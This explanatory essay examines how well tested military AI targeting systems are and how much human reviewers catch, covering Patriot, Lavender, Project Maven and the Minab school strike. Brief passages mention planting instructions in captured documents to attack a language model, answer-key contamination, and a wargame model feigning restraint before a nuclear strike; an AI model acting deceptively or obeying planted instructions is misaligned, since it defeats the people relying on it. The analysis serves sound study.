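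Official reviews provide better evidence than memory for the US military, at least around 2000. In December of that year, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed testing across the department. It reported that the military was fielding systems below the top category of major programmes "without adequate testing", and that there was growing evidence of poor testing in the top category as well. DOT&E wrote a year later that little had changed. Both bodies wanted more testing and may have set a high standard, but they were describing general practice rather than a handful of disasters. Their finding supports the claim that the US military often fielded technology before testing it properly. It does not show how often those systems later failed, and some of them, such as the Predator, were worth having.

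## Giving a machine a part in a decision

In their early wars, the Predator and JSTARS mostly showed commanders where to look, and people decided what to attack. Armed forces often say that AI, too, only advises and that a person makes the decision. The value of that assurance depends on how large a part the software plays and how many of its mistakes the person catches.

### A ladder of roles

The roles that software can play in a decision form a ladder.

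| Role | What the software does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Puts all the information in order for people to examine | No attack |
| Flagging | Picks out some items and leaves the rest unseen | No attack |
| Recommending | Ranks targets or proposes an action | No attack |
| Acting unless a person objects | Starts an action that a person can stop | The attack goes ahead |
| Acting alone | Acts without asking anyone | The attack goes ahead |

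The largest step is from a machine that recommends an attack to one that carries it out unless a person objects. An attack that would have needed someone's approval then happens even if that person is slow, distracted or asleep.

Software can take on a larger part in a decision without any change to its code. Suppose an army unit is looking for trucks that launch rockets. A program scores drone pictures of 600 vehicles a day, from 0 to 100, by how closely each vehicle resembles a launcher. Six analysts, working eight hours each, look at every picture, starting with the highest scores. They have almost five minutes per vehicle, and the program only sets the order in which they view the pictures.

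Then four of the analysts move to another front. The remaining two open only the 200 pictures that score above 70, so nobody sees a launcher that scores 60. The enemy's crews learn to drive away within minutes of firing. The commander asks for a ranked list of targets, and the analysts approve the top ones in under a minute each. When that proves too slow, the gunners are put under a standing order to fire at any vehicle scoring above 95 unless an analyst objects within 30 seconds. One night the only analyst on duty is on an unrelated phone call when the 30 seconds pass, and the gunners fire.

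In effect, the program chose that target alone, although its scores mean the same thing as when six people checked every picture. A test that justified using it to sort pictures does not show that it is accurate enough to direct gunfire.

Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, can be switched to a higher level of automation. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that in semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, thinks poor training has the same effect as switching to automatic mode. He writes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". US rules required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and in his experience officials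 could consider the rule met by little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

### How many errors a reviewer leaves

If a share *e* of the machine's recommendations is wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, then:

share of recommendations that are wrong and get through = e × (1 − c)

If the machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 percent are wrong (*e* = 10 percent), reviewers who catch half of the errors (*c* = 50 percent) let 50 wrong recommendations through. They would have to catch 90 percent to reduce that to 10.

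Review can achieve that if the reviewers have enough time and have information the machine lacks. But people who claim that a reviewer makes an unproven system safe are assuming a high *c*, which usually nobody has measured. If *e* is 5 percent and *c* is 90 percent, then out of every 1,000 recommendations, 5 wrong ones get through. If *e* is 20 percent and *c* is 25 percent, 150 get through. An army that has tested neither the machine nor the reviewers cannot tell which of these cases describes its own system. It could estimate *c* by adding recommendations it knows are wrong to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they reject.

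As with any random guesser, a reviewer who tosses a coin will catch half the errors but also throw out half the correct recommendations. If *r* is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers reject, then:

share of approved recommendations that are wrong = e(1 − c) ÷ [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A careful reviewer who rejects half of the wrong ones and none of the right ones approves 950, of which 5.3 percent are wrong. A reviewer who tosses a coin approves 500 on average, and 10 percent of those are wrong, the same share as before the review.

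Speed and volume both reduce *c*. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations takes about 167 hours at ten minutes each. At 20 seconds each, it takes less than six hours, but reviewers don't have time to read the evidence. Software such as the US military's Project Maven lets a small staff handle many more targets. If the machine produces 5,000 recommendations instead of 1,000 and the same reviewers catch only 20 percent of the errors, 400 wrong recommendations pass instead of 50.

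Trust also reduces *c*. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people accepted more errors from automation with constant accuracy than from automation whose accuracy varied. Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of errors as a machine improves. In the extreme case, if reviewers who used to catch half the errors stop checking altogether, halving *e* from 10 to 5 percent leaves the same number of errors uncaught.

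Some errors would survive even a slow, skeptical review, because the reviewer relies on the same bad data as the machine. Suppose the software marks a man as a fighter because of his phone number, but he bought the phone second-hand from a fighter. The reviewer sees the same number in the file. If 60 of the 100 errors come from records like this, and reviewers catch none of those but 80 percent of the other 40, they catch 32 and miss 68. To catch errors like this one, reviewers would need a separate source of information, such as someone who knows the man, rather than more time.

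### Experiments with machine advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond to advice from a machine. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one. In most rounds, the person then got a suggestion, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

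People changed their answers in 23 percent of cases. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It was 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers concluded that a little knowledge leads people to trust AI too much, while more knowledge corrects this.

That is plausible, but the experiment counted changed answers, and changing an answer is right when the advice is correct. The participants also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had little reason to trust their own judgment over anyone's advice.

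Kahn and colleagues did count errors in their newer study. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to the AI's answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for the public.

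This is evidence against the fear that young officers will accept whatever a computer proposes. The researchers suggest that military training may be responsible, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the other group. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

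The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That probably exaggerates their distrust, because the figure seems to include people who kept an answer that was already right. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, about four-ninths of them with AI advice, which makes about 1,560 trials. The paper counts 1,592, so it almost certainly includes the trials in which the person and the AI agreed.

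Neither experiment gives a value of *c* for a real targeting cell. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer often sees the machine's recommendation first. The cadets were taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, while a reviewer may be on the hundredth target of a night shift. The study also tested only whether people follow wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether they notice when a machine fails to warn them.

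The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6 percent of the time when it was described as still being tested. The researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random in both cases, so the description alone made the difference. Relying more on a well-tested system is sensible, but an army that falsely describes its software as well tested weakens its reviewers' check on the machine.

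### The Vincennes: correct data, wrong report

The formula includes only the errors that people fail to remove, but people can also introduce errors. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner to Dubai, for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the results. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from an airfield that the Iranian military also used. A crewman checked the aircraft's identification signal and got a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from a military plane on the ground, since his equipment did not automatically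 follow the airliner away from the airfield. From then on, much of the crew took the airliner for a fighter.

The ship's recordings show that the airliner was climbing steadily and had reached almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile. But a petty officer kept reporting that it was descending towards the ship, and several others remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the report on without looking at his console, which would have shown the climb. He said later that he "had no reason to doubt them". Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress expects an attack and misperceives whatever does not fit. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

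Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was approaching and had not answered warnings. The investigating officer wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

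Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of people wrongly rejecting a machine's advice. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the 1988 investigation contradicts this. Crowe wrote in it that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. Aegis did measure the altitude correctly, but the crew misreported it.

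Aegis was on the lowest rung of the ladder, sorting and displaying information, and the investigation found that it worked as designed. Yet the large screens the captain used could not show an aircraft's altitude changing, so Crowe recommended looking for a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find this problem, testers would have had to watch a tired and frightened crew use the displays, because a test of the radar alone would have missed it.

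### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq made the opposite mistake and trusted their machine too much. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and in the F-18 case it had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

The Defense Science Board (2005) identified three main shortfalls. The electronic system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones performed very poorly. Patriot batteries were badly connected to other air defences, so a crew could be "very much alone". Patriot ran largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to the war they were in.

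Before the identification failures, exercises had shown that the Patriot system's rate of positive identification was too low, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing recommended operating the system manually.

Rare targets made the problem worse, as they do in polygraph screening. During the war, Patriot fired at nine real ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, only about one for every 20,000 missions, but they accounted for two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent.

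The loss of the F-18 shows how a human safeguard can fail. Hawley reports that after the Tornado incident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none and hit the F-18.

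The Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts that this is enough without much better training, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost always works. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, but the Army later reduced its crews' experience and training.

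Human control has drawbacks too. The Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force required its own approval for every shot. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain approval. Luckily, no more missiles came. He accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm human operators and that automation is necessary there. The automatic mode was dangerous, however, when the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

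### Lavender and the 20-second review

The most disputed recent case is Lavender, an Israeli AI system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publication +972 Magazine, reported that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of people as suspects for assassination.

According to the +972 article, as quoted by iSideWith, Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and found it 90 percent accurate in identifying links to Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists. Longreads (2024) quotes a source who said that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

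If that account is right, Lavender was given a larger part in decisions by order, as the launcher-hunting program was. The sample check was better than no test, and several hundred cases are enough for a rough estimate. The 90 percent figure also appears to be a predictive value, but it measured links to Hamas, and a person can have a link without being a fighter. If the staff checked Lavender's selections against the same records it had used, they would also have missed any errors in those records.

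Even if the 90 percent accuracy figure is right, 1,000 of every 10,000 names are wrong. Checking that the target is a man removes women from the list, but it doesn't catch men whom the software has wrongly linked to Hamas. For that kind of error, *c* would be close to zero. The Conversation adds that, according to +972, another system alerted the military when marked people returned home, often to their families. A wrong name could therefore lead to other people's deaths too.

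The Israeli military says that the computer's data is only advisory and that people make the key targeting decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully verify +972's claims without access to the military's systems. Citing a later Washington Post report, Kahn and colleagues consider the claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect", and attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept.

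The length of the reviews therefore remains in doubt. But the military's statement that people decide fits either account, because an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has still made the decision. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many they rejected would help settle the dispute. Someone independent would also have to check a sample of the approved targets against evidence that Lavender had not used, to find out how many wrong names reviewers approved.

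## Project Maven and AI target selection, 2017 to 2026

The US military first used Project Maven, its best-known programme for AI in targeting, in December 2017. In February 2026, it used Maven to help choose about 1,000 targets in Iran in a single day, and it hit a primary school that day. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how often Maven is wrong, so most of the evidence comes from leaks, outside monitors and a few accuracy figures.

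### A detector and a platform

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes two main parts of Project Maven. The first is computer vision software, which picks out objects in images and video. The Pentagon and its contractors trained it on vast amounts of footage from drones and other sensors, then ran it on live footage from Iraq, Syria and Somalia. The second is the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines many kinds of data on one screen. The data company Palantir, which stepped in after Google left the project in 2018 following protests, supplies the platform.

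In the Iran war, the platform combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Beyond the detector's task of flagging objects, the platform identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed ways to attack, including which munitions to use.

The platform also uses Claude, a large language model made by the AI company Anthropic, but accounts of its role differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Claude scans and summarises documents. Military Times reports that it ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Claude would be near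 the bottom of the ladder of roles if it only summarises documents, and in the middle if it suggests targets.

In October 2019, during the American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat was telling the truth, the attack was a mistake, but a test of vehicle detection would still have counted Maven's detection as a success because there really was a vehicle.

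### What the accuracy figures cover

The main published figures for Maven's detector come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024. Military Times cites them, along with a result for a separate Air Force system.

| Who or what identified the objects | Conditions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | Overall | 84% |
| Maven | Overall | About 60% |
| Maven | Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% |
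| Experimental Air Force targeting AI, 2021 | Real conditions | About 25% |

These figures don't separate misses from false alarms, such as labelling a farmer's tractor as a tank. The table also has no figure for how well people do in bad weather, so it doesn't show whether they still do better than the software there. The Maven figures are at least two years old, so the current software may be better.

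A detector that is less accurate than people can still be useful if it searches more footage. Suppose an area contains 1,000 rocket launchers, and analysts have time to watch only a tenth of the drone video, which shows 100 of them. If the analysts spot 84 percent, they find 84 launchers. Software that searches all the video and spots 60 percent finds 600. That is a good reason to let the software flag vehicles, but people still need to check them because it might also flag thousands of ordinary trucks.

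Performance also depends on what the enemy does. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives against targets in the open. Test results on exposed vehicles would therefore be a poor guide to how the software performs against camouflaged ones.

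The Air Force's experimental system also overstated its accuracy, reporting 90 percent confidence when it was right only about 25 percent of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Such a rating could make human review worse, since a reviewer has less reason to look closely at a target marked 90 percent certain.

There is even less evidence for the language model. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a general benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. That range is too wide to be much help, the benchmark dates from 2025, and answering short factual questions is a different task from summarising a supplied file.

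The Pentagon does not appear to have published error rates for the platform's proposed targets or for Claude's summaries and rankings, or the share of errors that reviewers catch. Even the number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified, according to Shabibi.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Advocates of AI targeting claim that it makes strikes more accurate and reduces harm to civilians. In November 2026, Airwars looked for this effect in Somalia, where it has tracked reported US strikes since 2007. It compared its records from the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the numbers.

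| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

(The last row follows from the first two.)

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians is more relevant to accuracy, but it provides only weak evidence of a change. It rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31). With numbers this small, a difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in four even if the risk per strike had not changed.

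The rules for strikes also changed in 2017. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that for most of Barack Obama's presidency, US forces could target suspected members of the militant group al-Shabab only if they judged them a threat to the United States. In March 2017, a directive from President Donald Trump allowed them to kill anyone they deemed a member. It also required less coordination between military and intelligence agencies before a strike. Looser rules could increase both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without AI.

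The directive came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes strikes under the old and new rules. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven arrived would be fairer, but would leave even fewer strikes to count.

US Africa Command and Airwars disagree about how many civilians died. The Intercept (2020) reported that the command denied killing any civilians in a strike for which Airwars had local reports of deaths and injuries, and that it was reassessing several earlier attacks. If Airwars missed or overcounted deaths equally in both periods, the comparison would still hold, but better reporting in the second period could make deaths appear to increase.

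So the comparison does not show that Maven caused more civilian deaths. The Intercept's headline for the analysis, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the timing but easy to misread as a claim about the cause. The analysis found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but this does not disprove the advocates' claim, because Maven might have prevented some deaths while the new rules caused others.

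The Pentagon could find out much more than Airwars can, because it can look up which strikes used Maven and compare them with strikes made without it in the same months and under the same rules. It rarely discloses which strikes used the software, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was far larger. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the rate at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. In March, the Pentagon made Maven an official programme of record and pressed all the services to adopt it by September.

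A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that average does not show how long anyone took to approve a target. According to Albergotti, the United States had spent decades listing fixed sites in Iran, with military lawyers checking the list. Reviewers would normally look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. How thorough they could be depended on how many there were and how long they had, and the Pentagon has disclosed neither.

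Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which sometimes crash but, he argues, have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. Companies can calculate a car's crash rate from its crashes and the miles it has driven, but nobody has published the equivalent figure for Maven, which would be the share of the 13,000 strikes in Iran that hit the wrong target. Albergotti also points out that automation allows more strikes. If software halved the share of strikes that were mistakes but tripled the number of strikes, there would be 50 percent more mistakes.

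### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from more than 150 to 182. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

The change was visible in satellite images. An analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and painted walls. The school also had its own website.

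Reporters have given three accounts of what went wrong. Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported in the news outlet Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed those who had gathered intelligence and built the target list over the years. He writes that the military mostly used AI at the time to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list. He adds that AI probably would not have made this error, since it could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school with an internet search.

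That last point is a guess. AI can compare images, but it could have found the school at Minab only if somebody had asked for such a comparison, and military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anybody had.

According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times traced the error to 2019, when an analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The information never reached commanders. Analysts later reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The core of the database is a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Congress's auditor, the GAO, had pointed out long-standing faults in 2020.

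Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone ordered it before the Iran strikes.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a broader Bloomberg account based on information from more than two dozen current and former officials. The headline overstates the findings. Officials named over-reliance on AI, but also outdated intelligence, a rushed timetable and cuts to civilian-protection teams. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The rules did not require a specialist in civilian harm to review the site before the strike, and none did.

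Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true. Maven might meet its specification, and so pass verification, but fail validation because its users relied on it for a job outside that specification.

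The three accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, since all of them include an old military record that people had failed to correct. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack a school. The accounts differ over whether Maven made the error harder to catch, as automation bias would predict. If staff relied on Maven to find changes they would otherwise have looked for themselves, the software contributed even though it worked as Palantir intended. But if they would have trusted the old record anyway, the school might have been hit without any AI. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which of these is true.

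The timetable may matter as much as the software. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration ordered the assault in the last days of February, which left less time to finalise targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, said that rushing to hit targets chosen in advance is different from reacting to an attack, especially in a war launched by choice. The school had stood there for years, so waiting another day to check the list would probably have done little harm, unless surprise depended on that date.

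### The report that stayed unreleased

A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible for the strike, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). A general from outside Central Command then carried out an independent review. Lawmakers said he had submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held it since, Egypt Independent reports. An official told KEYT that the command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

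Central Command's head said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon still called the inquiry ongoing, while other officials said it had been nearly complete for months. Bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the report. Until the Pentagon does so, the account of over-reliance on AI depends on anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer to blame the software or the people who cut their colleagues' jobs.

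The main published official finding comes from United Nations investigators, who found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said the United States had not done "everything feasible" to make sure it was attacking a military site. That judgement concerns the duty to check a target, and it would apply whether people or software had proposed the target.

### Testing the parts and testing the chain

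A better detector might not have saved the school. Even if Maven had recognised every vehicle and building in a picture without error, it would still have passed on a false military label from the database, especially if it was working from a seven-year-old image. Testers could have measured the detector's accuracy for months without finding this fault.

More checks may not help either, if they all use the same information. Suppose a school is on the target list by mistake, and four separate checks stand between the list and the missile. If each check misses one mistake in ten, and the misses are independent, the chance that the mistake gets through is:

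0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

But if all four reviewers look at the same old record, the rest will probably make the same mistake as the first. The chance that all four are wrong could then be close to one in ten, and a fifth reviewer with the same file would hardly reduce it. An army that tested each check separately and multiplied the results would believe its process was a thousand times safer than it was.

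Two kinds of test could reveal this problem. Before a war, an independent team could compare a random sample of listed sites with recent satellite images, online maps and business listings. This would not require special technology. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, Albergotti writes. During an exercise, testers could add false records to the target database and have the usual staff run the whole process at wartime speed. The number of false targets still on the final list would measure how well the data, software and people work together.

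The chain is difficult to test because it keeps changing. In January 2026, the Pentagon set a goal of adopting new leading AI models within 30 days of their release. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, it increased the number of approved suppliers of such models for its most secret networks from one to eight. A test of the chain with one model and ten civilian-harm specialists is weak evidence about a chain with another model and one specialist. Testing the parts is still necessary because it shows engineers what to fix, and it is usually cheaper to repeat. But the team could sample the target list every month, whichever model the Pentagon uses.

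Palantir has since changed Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. This could help if Maven has access to recent images or notes like the one from 2019, but it could do harm if staff check less themselves as a result. Suppose reviewers used to catch 60 percent of outdated records by hand, and the new feature catches 50 percent. If reviewers keep checking and the two methods fail independently, together they catch 80 percent. If reviewers rely on Maven alone, the share caught falls from 60 percent to 50 percent.

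## Why tests of AI systems prove less than tests of other equipment

The chain behind Maven's strikes is hard to test because its staff, data and software keep changing, but an AI system is harder to test than most equipment even when it stays the same. An engineer who has fired a howitzer at targets 10 and 20 kilometres away can predict fairly well where its shells will land at 15, because the laws of physics make a shell's flight change smoothly with distance. A program that recognises tanks in photographs taken at noon and at four o'clock will probably recognise them at two, but no such law guarantees it.

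The difference comes from how developers build AI systems. In machine learning, they show a program many examples and adjust it whenever it gives a wrong answer, instead of writing the rules themselves. The result is a formula with perhaps hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, or billions in a large language model, and most of them have no meaning that a tester could check. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists this opacity, along with sensitivity to small changes in the input, among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests. It treats older AI programs, whose rules people wrote by hand, as "just software".

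AI does have one advantage, which is that testers can run a program thousands of times overnight, while each missile test uses up a missile. They can therefore easily measure precisely how the program performs on one kind of case. But they learn little about how it performs at dusk by testing it on ten thousand photographs taken at noon.

### A missile seen from above

The Air Force's experimental targeting program is an example of distribution shift. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well in perfect conditions, when its data came from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. When its developers gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence.

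A program like this learns whatever patterns go with the right label in its examples. If every example shows a missile from the side, those patterns might include the shape of its shadow, which looks different from above. The program also calculates its confidence from the patterns it has learned, so a change that makes its answers wrong can leave its confidence high.

The evidence for these figures is weak. They come from the spoken remarks of a general, who said "maybe" before the 25 percent, and the article doesn't give the number of images used in the test. Maven's detector also did much worse in poor visibility, but people also see less in bad weather, so distribution shift may not explain the whole drop.

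The obvious remedy is to train and test the program on more kinds of images. Developers of driverless cars do this by collecting more footage of streets, but armies have few pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from unusual angles, so researchers increasingly use artificial images. Someone then has to test whether a program that recognises missiles in artificial images also recognises real ones.

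### The same question in different words

A change of wording can be enough to invalidate a language model's test result. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared people with language models in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The researchers sometimes had a model write out a discussion among the players on a team and sometimes told it to state the team's actions directly. This choice affected how many moves the model made and how aggressive they were, although the crisis was the same.

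Suppose testers ask a model 100 factual questions, each in five wordings. It answers 80 correctly in each wording, but only 60 correctly in all five. The score on a test that used one wording would be 80 percent. An officer who words the questions differently could still expect 80 percent on average, but couldn't rely on the model to answer a particular question correctly just because it had done so in the test.

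### An enemy who learns

Enemies adapt to all kinds of equipment, for example by jamming radars and digging deeper bunkers. A detector trained on pictures is easier to adapt to, because enemies can try cheap disguises and see which vehicles get hit, without knowing how the software works.

Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of rocket launchers in the open and 30 percent of those under nets. If one launcher in ten has a net during the test, the detector finds 84 percent overall. If nine in ten have nets a month later, it finds 36 percent. The overall rate falls because more launchers are under nets, even though the software and its detection rate for each group haven't changed.

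Predictions of an enemy's behaviour can fail in the same way. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play rival leaders in simulated nuclear crises and predict each other's next moves. In one game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns. Citing that restraint, its opponent, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, predicted a purely conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear attack. It is unclear whether the earlier restraint was a deliberate trick, but the prediction was wrong either way. A test over the first 18 turns would not have revealed this failure.

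An enemy can also attack a language model through its input, for example by planting instructions in a document he expects the other side to capture. Testers can try such attacks themselves, but only the ones they think of.

### A new model every month

The Pentagon's goal of adopting new AI models within 30 days of their release leaves little time for testing. If a full test takes six weeks and the army replaces the model every month, it will never use a fully tested model.

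Test results for one AI model may not hold for the model that replaces it. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested two successive OpenAI models in simulated international crises. GPT-3.5 had an average escalation score about twice as high as GPT-4's and sometimes used nuclear weapons, which GPT-4 never did. An army that had tested only GPT-3.5 would have badly misjudged GPT-4. The newer model was more cautious in this case, but the next replacement could be less so.

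The journalist Michael Peck reported in March 2026 that the Defense Department and US intelligence were looking for a system that could keep testing new models as they came out. It would run hostile prompts, simulate failing networks, and compare how people, AI, and people working with AI perform. Automatic tests could catch many changes within hours. The comparisons with people will take longer because they require finding officers and running the exercise again.

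### Faulty questions and recognisable tests

When a gunner fires at a target, anyone can see where the shot hit. Many AI tests can't be scored until a person has decided what the correct answer is, and that person is sometimes wrong.

Suppose the answer key to a 100-question test is wrong on 10 questions. A program that makes no mistakes scores 90, and one that gets 5 percent of the other 90 questions wrong scores about 86. A program whose training data included the answer key scores 100 because it repeats the key's mistakes, so it ranks above the program that makes none. The test is least useful for comparing very good programs, because their real error rates are lower than the answer key's. Rivera and colleagues name contamination, which includes this kind of leak, as one of the problems that make language models hard to evaluate.

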